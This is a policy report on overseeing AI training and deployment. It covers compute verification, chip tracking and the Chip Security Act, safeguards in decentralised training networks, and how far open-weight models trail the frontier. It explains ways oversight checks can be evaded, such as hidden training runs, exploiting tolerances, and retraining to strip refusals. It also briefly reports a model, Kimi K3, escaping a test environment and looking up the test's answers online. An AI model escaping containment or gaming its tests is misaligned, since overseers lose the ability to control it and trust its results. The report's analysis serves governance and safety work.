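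A classifier that is 95% accurate can still raise mostly false alarms when training jobs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training and that the classifier is wrong 5% of the time about both kinds. It would find 95 of the training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others, so only about one alarm in six would be correct. These classifiers also do worse when a training run is spread over several providers, and nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work.

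A stricter method, called proof-of-learning, repeats part of the training. The owner saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and records which data the model processed in between. The verifier picks some intervals at random, starts from the saved weights, trains on the same data and compares the result with the next saved copy. If a tenth of the intervals were false, a verifier who repeated 20 intervals would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one false one. If only a hundredth were false, the chance would be about 18%. The method is therefore good at exposing a largely invented record but often misses a small amount of hidden training.

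Researchers have tested proof-of-learning in experiments, but it only covers jobs that the owner declares, so an owner could document one training run and hide another. To close this gap, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save hashes of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and ask the owner to account for every hash they found. The two sides could repeat the training on a neutral cluster that both trusted, so that the inspectors never took the model away. Shavit acknowledges that the secure and efficient procedures this needs don't exist yet.

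Low-communication training would make part of verification easier. The shared weights and compressed updates in a run like Covenant-72B already provide much of the record that a verifier needs. Some networks check their members in a similar way for their own reasons. Mixed hardware makes it harder to compare a repeated calculation with the original, because different chips round slightly differently and the results won't match exactly. The verifier has to accept small differences, which a dishonest node can exploit. A regulator also depends on the network to keep the records and hand them over.

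### Which chips would escape

The chips that people already own limit all four functions. Nobody can add a licensing circuit to a finished chip, though software can add some functions. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location checks on H100s, which needed no new hardware because the chips already contain a suitable key. But according to Voltgrid News, the signed reports in Fleet Intelligence work only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older chips will matter less as newer ones do more work for the same electricity. In the meantime, anyone who wants to avoid the rules can use older chips at a higher running cost.

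Gaming cards are a harder case because there may never be a rule for them. Manufacturers could add the missing features to new models, but Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware. A network could then avoid the enforcement functions by using gaming cards, though their small memories would limit it.

Foreign chips may also lack these enforcement functions. The United States can impose conditions on Nvidia and other American designers, but it has no such power over Huawei. If the conditions drove customers to Huawei, fewer of the world's chips would have the functions. This objection is weak for now because Huawei is still far behind in quality and quantity, but it would become more serious if China caught up.

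Physical access is the most serious limit for volunteer networks, because inspectors could hardly visit thousands of homes to check for tampering. Owners could send in their cards or show them on video, but the CSET researchers rejected both methods as not secure enough.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American bill on these functions is the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling measure. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would also require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip.

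An amended text from June 2026 (House Rules Committee, 2026) gives the Commerce Department a year to start requiring a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must reliably show whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country of concern. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and company statements as alternatives to a timed signal.

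The bill is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to *Chip Security Act* (The Lobby News). Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. On 9 December, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the House's final version of the defence bill included the act and that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days.

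In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately assured him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence from foreign neoclouds supports Foster's account, at least for its newest chips.

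*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, an article from Tech Policy Press, makes a better objection, which is that a chip's location doesn't show how it is being used. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company's local customers or training a model for an intermediary with links to China. This is a limited problem for a law against smuggling, which is about where chips go, but it would be a fundamental one for a law that regulates their use, such as a law about decentralised training.

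The act would have little direct effect on volunteer networks because it covers exported chips. A volunteer in Ohio with an American server would be unaffected. The original bill, on the website of the House Select Committee on China, defines the chips by their export-control class, which also includes the fastest gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090. Unless the final version exempts them, some volunteers abroad could end up with trackable cards. A card that can prove its identity to an American agency could also prove it to a network or a regulator, so the act might eventually make other checks easier.

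### Kill switches, back doors and privacy

A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely, and a back door gives someone hidden access to it. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in mid-2025, and Transformer suggests that the tracking bill had added to their concerns. Nvidia responded that its chips had neither feature and should never have them. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes the company as saying "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", because hackers could use it too.

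A server can verify a chip's location without being able to read the owner's data or stop the chip. It sends the chip a number and receives a signature in return. Nvidia's technical objection therefore doesn't apply to location checks, but the company also has a commercial objection, because foreign customers may not trust that the checks are this limited and can buy from someone else. A location check could also become a kill switch if a later rule required disabling any chip that failed it, as some researchers have proposed.

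Offline licensing is a kill switch, but Nvidia's warning about hackers applies to some versions more than others. If chips obeyed a signed shutdown command, a thief who stole the signing key could disable all of them at once. If chips instead needed regular permits to keep running, the thief could issue permits to anyone, which would defeat the control but leave the chips running. The greater danger is that the chips stop receiving permits. A hospital that relied on licensed chips could lose the use of them if the licensing office had a failure, or if the hospital's government had a dispute with the government that issues the permits.

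Supporters have proposed answers to both worries. If the security processor's design were public, independent experts could examine it, and Ansari mentions two open designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, as possible starting points. Openness would address the fear of a secret back door but not undiscovered mistakes. A chip could also require signatures from a majority of a group of governments, so that no single government could use permits as a weapon. Nobody has worked out the details of this arrangement, such as what happens when a member doesn't respond. China would have little reason to join a group in which the United States and its allies could outvote it.

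Privacy is a smaller problem for data centres than for individuals. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that timed signals protect privacy and don't allow government surveillance. That is largely true for a company's servers, because the signals give only a rough location and reveal nothing about the data. For someone with a single card at home, regular replies to these signals would also show when the computer was on and roughly when its owner had moved to another city. A permanent key could let different verifiers recognise the same card wherever it was used.

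Cryptographers have a partial solution called anonymous attestation, in which a chip proves that it belongs to a large group of genuine chips without revealing which one it is. This would work for a network whose operators only need to check that its nodes run approved software. A regulator couldn't combine it with a chip registry, because using the registry requires identifying the chip that is replying.

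## Can a network enforce safeguards on its own members?

A network can enforce rules on its members if someone controls something they need, such as admission, payment or the latest version of the model. Covenant-72B, INTELLECT-2 and Pluralis-8B were all presented as permissionless training runs, but a company or small group had this kind of control over each one. They used it to keep out slow, faulty or dishonest machines. None of their checks tested whether the training data or the finished model was dangerous, though several could be extended to do so.

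### Points of control in "permissionless" networks

Covenant-72B came closest to open admission, but registering on the Bittensor blockchain gave a node no influence over the model. In each round, every node was meant to update its copy of the model using only the submissions that the validator chose. If a node ignored that choice, its copy would have diverged from the shared model, and its later submissions would have scored badly.

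*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring system, Gauntlet, and an earlier run that used it to train a model with 1.2 billion weights. Bittensor sets payments by combining scores from several validators, who put up tokens that they can lose if they behave dishonestly. But to keep things simple, the earlier run took the list of accepted nodes and the official copy of the model from the validator with the most tokens at stake, so that validator alone decided whose work counted.

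Two companies handled other parts of the Covenant-72B run. Cloudflare stored and time-stamped all the updates, so it could have interrupted the run by closing accounts. Covenant AI prepared the training text and put it online for the nodes to download. Lidin and colleagues also report that the team turned the finished model into a chatbot offline by training it on 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and worked problems. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage, but the network's members had no part in it for Covenant-72B.

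In INTELLECT-2, a new node's software checked the machine, reported to a directory and waited for a central program, the orchestrator, to invite it and give it work. Prime Intellect also ran the servers that distributed new weights, and those servers accepted connections only from active nodes. The system penalised and expelled any node that submitted a file that failed the checks. *INTELLECT-2* acknowledges that the orchestrator and the directory were centralised, and says the company plans to replace them with a peer-to-peer system.

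Pluralis kept the tightest control. Every node in its Agora system had to pass through a single service called the Authorizer, which can check four things:

- whether the machine has enough memory and a fast enough connection
- whether it runs an unmodified copy of Pluralis's software
- whether other nodes can reach it
- which account it belongs to, so that Pluralis can bar the owner as well as the machine

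The software check is hard to do well on someone else's computer, because an altered program can return false information about itself. A signed report from the chip would be stronger evidence, but most of the nodes had gaming cards that can't produce one.

An admitted node receives a signed digital pass with an expiry date. Other nodes check the pass themselves, so they don't have to contact the Authorizer each time they connect. Pluralis can remove a node by declining to renew its pass. The Authorizer also assigns each node to a stage of the model, and staff can change the entry requirements during a run.

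Pluralis could see much of what happened inside the network. One program alerted staff to any node that was present but had not been admitted. Nodes also reported their chip use, data traffic and gradient statistics. A regulator could have asked Pluralis for these records to find out who had taken part, when, and with how much compute.

Pluralis could have put the whole model together at any time, because it had machines in every stage and saved the checkpoints from which new nodes started. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but that was true of the contributors, who could join only the middle stages, and not of Pluralis.

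### What Gauntlet measures

Gauntlet pays nodes for making the model better at predicting text. The validator measures the model's loss on a random sample of training text, applies one node's update on a trial basis, and measures the loss again:

```
score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)
```

L is the loss, θ is the shared model, D is the sample of text and Δ is the node's update. The factor β makes the trial step smaller than a real one, because a single node's update is noisier than the average of many. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.498, the score is 0.002. A harmful or broken update usually raises the loss and gets a negative score.

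These scores vary a lot from round to round, and in the 1.2-billion-weight run the validator had time to test only five nodes per round. It therefore ranked those five against one another and used the results to update each node's long-term rating, much as chess players gain and lose rating points.

A node could still earn a good rating by copying another node's update. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each node its own portion of text in every round, and the validator compares how much the node's update improves the model on that text with how much it improves the model on a random sample. An honest node's update should help slightly more on the text the node trained on. A copied update should help about equally on both, so the comparison comes out positive about as often as negative. The validator multiplies the node's rating by a running average of these results, so the rating of a node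 that keeps copying falls close to zero.

The validator also runs quick checks on a larger group for late or missing updates, files in the wrong format, and copies of the model that are more than about three steps away from the validator's own. Each failure cuts the running average by a quarter, so five in a row reduce it to less than a quarter of its original value.

None of this establishes what a node trained on. Gauntlet lets nodes use more data than they were assigned, to encourage them to compete to produce better updates. An update that improved the model's general predictions and also taught it something dangerous could score well. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a bad update can get through before the node's score falls. They rescale the updates so that no node can dominate the average, which limits the damage from a single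 enormous update but gives less protection against modest ones that look normal.

### What an inference check proves

Most nodes in INTELLECT-2 wrote solutions to problems, and a dishonest node owner could have saved money by using a smaller model than the one Prime Intellect had sent. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's method for catching this. A language model writes one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once, so the method can check a solution much faster than a node can write one.

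1. While the node writes, it records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer at intervals of 32 tokens. Each record takes up only 258 bytes.
2. The node sends the text and the records to a validator.
3. The validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and calculates the same values.
4. If too many values differ, the validator rejects the work.

To allow for rounding differences between machines, the validator compares the rough size of each value (its exponent) and rejects the work if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. In tests with the correct model on various chips and software, at most 28 differed. When the researchers secretly added a short instruction to praise tacos in every answer, at least 67 differed, and when they used a different model, at least 125 differed. TOPLOC produced no errors in these experiments.

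This method has some weaknesses. A node could write the text with a model that needs less computing power, then run it through the correct one to produce the records. INTELLECT-2's validators tested for this separately by checking whether the correct model would have been likely to choose those tokens. Ong and colleagues also warn that slight retraining and minor changes to the instructions are much harder to detect. This matters for safety because a small amount of retraining can be enough to remove a model's refusals.

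TOPLOC checks only whether the promised model wrote an answer, so a dangerous answer from that model would pass. But if a network required its hosts to run a safety-trained version with fixed safety instructions, TOPLOC could expose many hosts that used something else. The validator already needs the full prompt and answer for its calculation, so it could also screen them for dangerous content. In a public service, this would mean that strangers read users' conversations.

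Screening would also have to be more thorough than the existing checks. INTELLECT-2's validators saved time by examining a random selection of the work. This is enough to deter owners who cheat for money, since they don't know which files the validator will examine and they lose their place if it catches them. To guard against dangerous answers, a network would have to screen every request before replying, because users keep the information even if a validator catches the answer later. This would cost more and slow the service down.

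### Safeguards that a network could add

| Point of control | Who held it | What they used it for | What else it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted training text (Covenant-72B) | Covenant AI | Supplying nodes with prepared text | Leave out dangerous material |
| Choice of updates (Covenant-72B) | A validator running Gauntlet | Selecting and rewarding useful work | Test the shared model for dangerous abilities |
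| Orchestrator (INTELLECT-2) | Prime Intellect | Inviting nodes and assigning work | Refuse forbidden jobs |
| TOPLOC checks (INTELLECT-2) | Prime Intellect | Confirming which model wrote a text | Screen requests and answers |
| Authorizer (Pluralis-8B) | Pluralis | Checking machines and accounts | Verify owners' legal identities |

Data rules would be the easiest to add, because an organiser already chooses the text. Covenant AI could have removed detailed virology papers, for example, before putting the text online. Gauntlet's comparison would have encouraged nodes to train on what remained, but it couldn't have stopped them from adding their own text. Agora is stricter. A node in a middle stage receives lists of numbers from the stage before it and never handles the text, so its owner can't choose different data. The owner could still send back false results, which is one reason Pluralis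 checks the software.

Capability tests before release are useful only if the members don't already have the model. In Covenant-72B, every participating node held all the weights after every round. Covenant AI could have decided not to publish after a worrying test result at the end, but by then at least 70 participants had held some version of the model, and any of them could have kept a copy. A network of this kind would have to test the model repeatedly during training and stop before it became dangerous. The validator is well placed to run these tests because it already keeps an up-to-date copy. Pluralis could have waited until the end of training to test its model, since no contributor had the first or last stage.

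Covenant AI's published comparison of its chatbot with other models covers 13 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, none of which measures dangerous abilities or refusals. This was a small omission for a model about as capable as one Meta had released almost three years earlier, but it would be serious for a model near the frontier.

An orchestrator can easily refuse certain jobs because it assigns all the work. But Prime Intellect has published the orchestrator's code, so people whose job was refused could set up their own orchestrator and invite the same machines. The software on each node could instead be written to refuse such jobs. Agora's software already enforces some rules on the machine it runs on. For example, it shuts itself down if it fails two of its last three averaging rounds. Owners who wanted to take part in a forbidden job could remove such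 a rule, so it would mainly help owners who didn't want their machines used that way.

Identity checks would make the other rules harder to evade, because an expelled member can otherwise return under a new name. Pluralis's accounts are a start, though they need not show a legal name. Bittensor's identifiers are weaker because they can change owners, which is why Lidin and colleagues could give only a minimum number of participants. A network that verified every member's identity would no longer be permissionless, and its builders would lose some of the people they most want to attract. They could reduce the loss by asking for identification only from members who run validators or handle users' requests.

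### Models that nobody can copy

Usage rules achieve little if members can copy the model and run it without those rules. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Pluralis, proposes a way to prevent this. Each node in a pipeline holds only one stage of the model. Because someone could still collect every stage by leaving and rejoining under different names, the stages keep changing so that those collected at different times don't work together.

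At regular intervals, a node chooses a random transform T, an operation on its output that the next node can exactly reverse. It builds T into the weights at the end of its own stage, and its neighbour builds the reverse operation, T⁻¹, into the weights at the start of the next:

```
V → VT
U → T⁻¹U
(VT)(T⁻¹U) = VU
```

V stands for the weights at the end of one stage and U for those at the start of the next. The two changes cancel out, so the model gives the same answers as before. Both nodes are then supposed to delete T.

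An example with single numbers shows why mismatched parts fail. Suppose one node multiplies its output by 5 and the next divides by 5. Later they add a factor of 3, so the first multiplies by 15 and the second divides by 15. A thief who copied the first part before this change and the second part after it would multiply by 5 and divide by 15, leaving the signal at a third of its correct size. In a real model, the transform mixes thousands of numbers at once, and the thief has no practical way to guess the correction.

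The transforms added little overhead in the researchers' tests. Applying one every 30 seconds increased a billion-weight model's response time by about 3%, its data traffic by 0.1% and its memory use by 10%. After 10,000 transforms, the model still predicted text as well as it had at the start. A model assembled from mismatched parts did no better than an untrained one. Retraining it to a fixed level of performance took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch.

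The protection this gives depends on the cost of the original model. Renting the machines for Covenant-72B would have cost roughly $2 million, and 60% of that is $1.2 million, which many organisations could pay. For a model that cost a billion dollars, the same percentage would be $600 million, which almost no one could pay. The transforms don't prevent people from training an imitation on the model's answers, which is a problem for every company that sells access to a model.

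The evidence comes from simulations of small models on single machines, and Long and colleagues say that actual delays will depend on the network. Their training tests used an optimiser called Muon, while Pluralis-8B used AdamW, which keeps an extra set of records that the method doesn't handle. They also assume that most participants are honest and that no attacker controls a large part of the network. Someone who had a node in every stage at once would get a complete, matching set of weights, which is a real danger in a network with only seven stages. Such a network could limit each person to one stage, but only with reliable identity checks.

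If the method works at full size, people will be able to use such a model only through the network. This would avoid the main difficulty with open-weight models, which is that users can remove the safeguards from a private copy. The network could screen requests, exclude people who misused the model, and withdraw a version that turned out to be dangerous. Text enters at the first stage and leaves at the last, so the operators of those two stages could apply the rules. Long and colleagues want to charge for access and share the income among contributors, and some of that income could pay for screening.

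The same design leaves no single holder of the model for an authority to order to stop. A node's owner could truthfully say that they had only one part of the model, which was useless alone. Nobody could give safety researchers the full weights to examine, although the researchers could still send the model queries. Long and colleagues warn that their method could help people host harmful services "without fear of takedown or forensic analysis". They suggest that a diverse group of participants jointly monitor the model and enforce usage policies, with public records that outsiders can check. This leaves open who would choose the group and what it could do about operators who ignored it.

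An unextractable model would be easier to control than an open-weight one if an accountable organisation managed access to it. Without such an organisation, it would be about as hard to withdraw as an open-weight model and much harder to inspect. To benefit from the method, a network would therefore need to settle who makes its rules before training the model.

### Who was in charge of Bittensor?

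The blockchain underneath Covenant-72B had its own points of control, which became visible when Covenant AI left Bittensor on 9 April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports accusations by Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, against Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves, who had been his co-author on the Gauntlet paper less than a year before. Dare said that Steeves had suspended token payments to the company's projects, taken away its power to moderate its own discussion channels, withdrawn support for its infrastructure, and sold tokens during disagreements to put pressure on it.

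The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports that Steeves replied the next day, saying he was unable to suspend payments. He had sold some of his tokens in Covenant AI's projects because, he said, the projects weren't running, and this had affected their payments as anybody's sale would. He said the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that Steeves called honest criticism.

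Both accounts come from people with money and reputations at stake, but even if Steeves's version is true, he could have had power without special access. Noda explains in *Bittensor's On-Chain DeepSeek Moment* that since late 2025 Bittensor has divided its payments among projects according to how many tokens investors move into each one. A project that loses more tokens than it gains receives nothing. Steeves said he had no privileges beyond those of other token holders, but an early investor with a large holding can affect a project's income far more than an ordinary holder can.

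Software upgrades offered more direct control. Three people held the keys needed to approve changes to the network. Dare claimed that Steeves effectively controlled all three, and Steeves's reply didn't address this. Whoever controlled the keys could have changed the rules for every project on the network, for example by requiring a safety check or removing one.

Covenant AI had some power too, because it could leave and sell its tokens. Yellow's *Bittensor's Most Powerful Builder Just Quit* reports that the company sold 37,000 of Bittensor's tokens for about $10.2 million. The token's price fell by 15% within two hours of the announcement. But Bittensor kept operating, and Steeves rebuilt the training project with other people. If Covenant AI had built safeguards into the project, the new team could have removed them.

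Steeves also proposed a new form of ownership, in which control of a project would depend on how long its owners committed their tokens. He expected the dispute to produce projects that "run headless", without a team in charge. This might protect projects from pressure by a founder, but it would also make safeguards harder to maintain, because the people responsible for them could change whenever investors moved their tokens.

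### Would paid operators adopt safeguards?

Operators on a network like Bittensor do what it pays them to do, and Gauntlet pays only for better predictions. It squares the scores before dividing the reward, to encourage operators to build one strong node instead of several weak ones. Squaring also magnifies the effect of a slightly lower score. If avoiding dangerous text lowered a node's score by 10% (measured from the lowest score in the network), its reward would fall by about 19%. An organiser can prevent this loss by removing such text from everyone's data, including the sample that the validator uses for scoring.

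Income from customers could give operators a reason to be careful, since businesses want a lawful, reliable service. On Bittensor, however, most of the money currently comes from newly created tokens. Noda cites an analysis from early 2026 that put these token payments at about $360 million a year, many times what the network's projects earned from users. An equal split among its 128 projects would give each about $2.8 million, enough for another run like Covenant-72B. A project can therefore survive by appealing to investors, even if no cautious customer would use it.

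Investors have reasons both to support and to oppose safeguards. A scandal could lower the token's price, and its fall in April showed how quickly investors react to bad news. Large financial firms that want to offer the token to pension funds would presumably prefer a network with some rules. But many people value these networks because nobody can censor them, and a project that began refusing requests might lose those supporters to a rival that didn't. An anonymous operator also keeps the income from a dangerous request, while other people suffer most of the harm.

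Operators are most likely to adopt safeguards that also protect their income. Checks on identity and software do this by keeping out people who would collect rewards for copied work, but refusing a dangerous request loses the operator a sale. A network could change this incentive by paying only the nodes that pass a safety test. Their owners would then compete to pass it as cheaply as possible, and a weak test would mostly reward those who had learned how to pass it.

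## What oversight is possible when models run on people's own machines?

When someone runs a model on their own computer, no company sees their questions or can refuse to answer them. The only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the model, which are fairly weak. Running a model on volunteers' machines or rented chips involves other people, but they often can't see what the user is asking and have little reason to look. Authorities have a better chance of noticing someone who runs thousands of copies of a large model, because that takes more chips than most people can buy or rent without leaving a record.

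### Who can see, refuse, record and ban

Most people use hosted models, which run on servers that a company controls. The company can check each prompt and answer with a classifier, a program that sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. It can also keep logs, look for suspicious patterns over several weeks, and close a user's account. If someone finds a weakness in these safeguards, the company can fix it for everyone at once.

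*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that these safeguards depend on controlling access to the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still screen its customers, but those customers can move to another host or run the model themselves.

| Arrangement | Who can see the prompts? | Who can refuse a request? | Who keeps logs? | Who can cut off a user? |
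|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The company | The company | The company | The company |
| One private computer | The computer's owner | Nobody else | Nobody, unless the owner wants to | Nobody else |
| Model split among volunteers | Possibly some of the nodes | Any node, but another may take over | Each node, if its owner wants to | Nobody acting alone |
| Rented chips | The renter, and possibly the chips' owner | The renter | The marketplace, for payments and hours | The marketplace or the chips' owner |

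Running a model on a private computer takes a downloaded file of weights and a free program, neither of which needs an internet connection after that. An employer or a school can still monitor the machines it owns. Other users often run models locally because there is no host. AISI notes that their data stays private and that no provider can change or withdraw a model they rely on.

When a model runs on someone's own machine, nobody else is watching it. In August 2026, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment and looked up the test's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Testers noticed because they were examining the model. If a model did something similar on a home computer, the owner might be the only person who could notice.

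Petals, which researchers released in 2022, was the best-known early system for running a model split among volunteers' machines. Several of those researchers also worked on SWARM, the pipeline method for training, and Petals used the same idea for inference. Each volunteer's machine held a few layers of the model. The user's computer turned the prompt into lists of numbers, sent them through a chain of these machines, and turned the result back into words.

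The volunteers handled numbers instead of text, but this gave users little privacy. A node with the first layers could work out the prompt from the numbers it received, and the developers warned people not to send sensitive data through the public network. In principle, such a node could also have screened prompts, but if it refused one, the user's software could try another node with the same layers. A user would be blocked completely only if every node holding a particular part of the model refused. If eight of the ten nodes with the first layers refused, the other two could still serve the user, but more slowly.

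Petals was also slow, because a model writes one token at a time and each token must pass through the whole chain. If there are ten stages and each step between them takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes at least half a second and a 600-token answer takes at least five minutes. Petals wrote about one token per second with BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. The delay matters less for bulk work, because the nodes can process many texts at once. Epoch AI reports that Prime Intellect used this kind of pipeline for SYNTHETIC-2, a decentralised project that generated training data.

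Newer programs such as exo and Parallax also split models among machines, and let people combine computers they already own. If one person owns all the machines, this allows no more oversight than a single private computer. Other networks avoid the delay caused by splitting a model by putting a whole model on each node. Chutes, a project on the Bittensor blockchain, took this approach and let customers send requests through a shared website. Such a website's operators can screen requests and close accounts much as an ordinary host can, even though the machines belong to many people.

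On marketplaces such as Vast.ai, people rent their chips to strangers by the hour. The customer gets a separate workspace on the owner's machine and can install any model there. Akash works similarly but records rental agreements on a blockchain.

The marketplace knows which account rented which chips, for how long and at what price, but normally doesn't see the prompts. The chips' owner controls the machine and could try to read its memory, though few would bother and customers would object. Both can end the rental but can't refuse a particular request. A large cloud provider is in much the same position, except that it has staff to investigate complaints, while the owner of a rented machine may be one person with a few cards. If the customer offers the model to other people, the customer becomes the host and can do everything a hosting company can.

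### How capable are local models?

The most capable open-weight models don't fit on a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and its successor uses the same base, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). Even at about half a byte per weight, the model would need 1.5 TB of memory, as much as 19 H100 chips have. People can download the best open-weight models, but most can run only much smaller ones.

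In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far such small models were behind the best ones. It first calculated the largest model that would fit on an RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 GB of memory that then cost under $2,500. The model's working memory of the conversation took about 7 GB and other software took 2 GB, which left 23 GB, enough for about 40 billion weights at 0.54 bytes each. It then compared the best open-weight models below that size with the best models of any kind.

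The average lag was six to seven months on an index of several tests and on two exams of knowledge and reasoning, but 12 months on LM Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. Small models may do well on exams partly because developers train them with those exams in mind, so 12 months may be closer to the difference that users notice. The 40 billion figure also assumes fairly short conversations. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers needs about 16 GB of working memory, which leaves room for only about 25 billion weights.

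A business owner's experience also suggests that exam scores overstate how capable small models are. In *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, Ellis (2026) describes running Alibaba's Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion weights on a workstation card. The card paid for itself within two or three months, but Ellis still couldn't trust the models to work unsupervised because they sometimes got stuck in endless loops or made things up, especially in the compressed versions that fit on gaming cards.

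Larger open-weight models, which need a server or a cluster, are closer to the frontier. Recent estimates of the gap come from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), AISI and Epoch AI.

| Estimate | Lag behind closed models | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | 3 months | Time since a closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score on a general index |
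| Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months | Length of the tasks that models can complete |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Daily comparison on an index of many tests |
| AISI, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks on networks |

The shortest estimate depends partly on timing. The lag is smallest on the day an open-weight model is released, then grows until a better one replaces it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Epoch AI averages over every day in the period, which gives a better idea of the usual lag. But it counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the closed model isn't significantly better. When it required the open-weight model to score higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

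The true gap is probably larger than most of these estimates. They mainly use public tests, which developers can tune their models for. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The estimates also leave out companies' unreleased models.

For safety, the lag in dangerous abilities matters more than the average lag across all abilities. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the long one. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the best closed American models.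 In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, at six to seven months.

AISI treats this lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Open-weight models can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. It also quotes the objection that defenders are slower to adapt, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. If so, a few months' warning is much less useful to a hospital than to a technology company.

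### Safeguards that travel with the weights

A developer who releases a model's weights can't monitor its users but can try to make the model safer, usually by training it to refuse harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can undo this training. AISI reports that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of open-weight models, even though it hadn't retrained the models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers still completed the evaluation.

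Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro after finding that its models got better at hacking as training continued. Maier explains that nobody had taught them this deliberately. The ability came from security-related text in the general training data and from security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the released version's training and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

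The company then measured the effect with a test based on real, recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to write a program that exploited each flaw.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

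The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3. The full version had scored about 57 percentage points higher than Kimi K3, and the removal reversed only about a sixth of that gain. The test is Moonshot's own, and outsiders can't easily check what the company removed. Mozilla examined 16 notable open-weight releases and found that none fully disclosed its training data.

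Even so, the comparison is useful evidence, because few developers publish results for the same model with and without a safeguard. It suggests that removing security material from the training data isn't enough to prevent a good programming model from hacking. Exploiting a flaw takes much the same skill as finding and fixing one, so a model can learn most of that skill from harmless code.

Moonshot justifies releasing the model on the grounds that it is still worse at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. This rule prevents an open-weight release from being the best public model at hacking, but it sets no fixed limit on how dangerous the release may be. If closed models become much better at hacking, the rule allows open-weight models to become much better too.

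Data removal seems to work better for specialised knowledge than for general skills. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text that left out material relevant to biological threats. The models knew much less about the subject but did as well as others on unrelated tests. Later training didn't easily restore the missing knowledge. Even when retrained on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, the models resisted tampering far better than those with safeguards added after training. Many of those added safeguards failed within a few dozen training steps.

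This is the most promising result for open-weight models, but the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool, so removal helps least when the information is easy to find. The experiment also doesn't show how long the protection would last against a well-funded group, because 300 million tokens is very little compared with a full training run.

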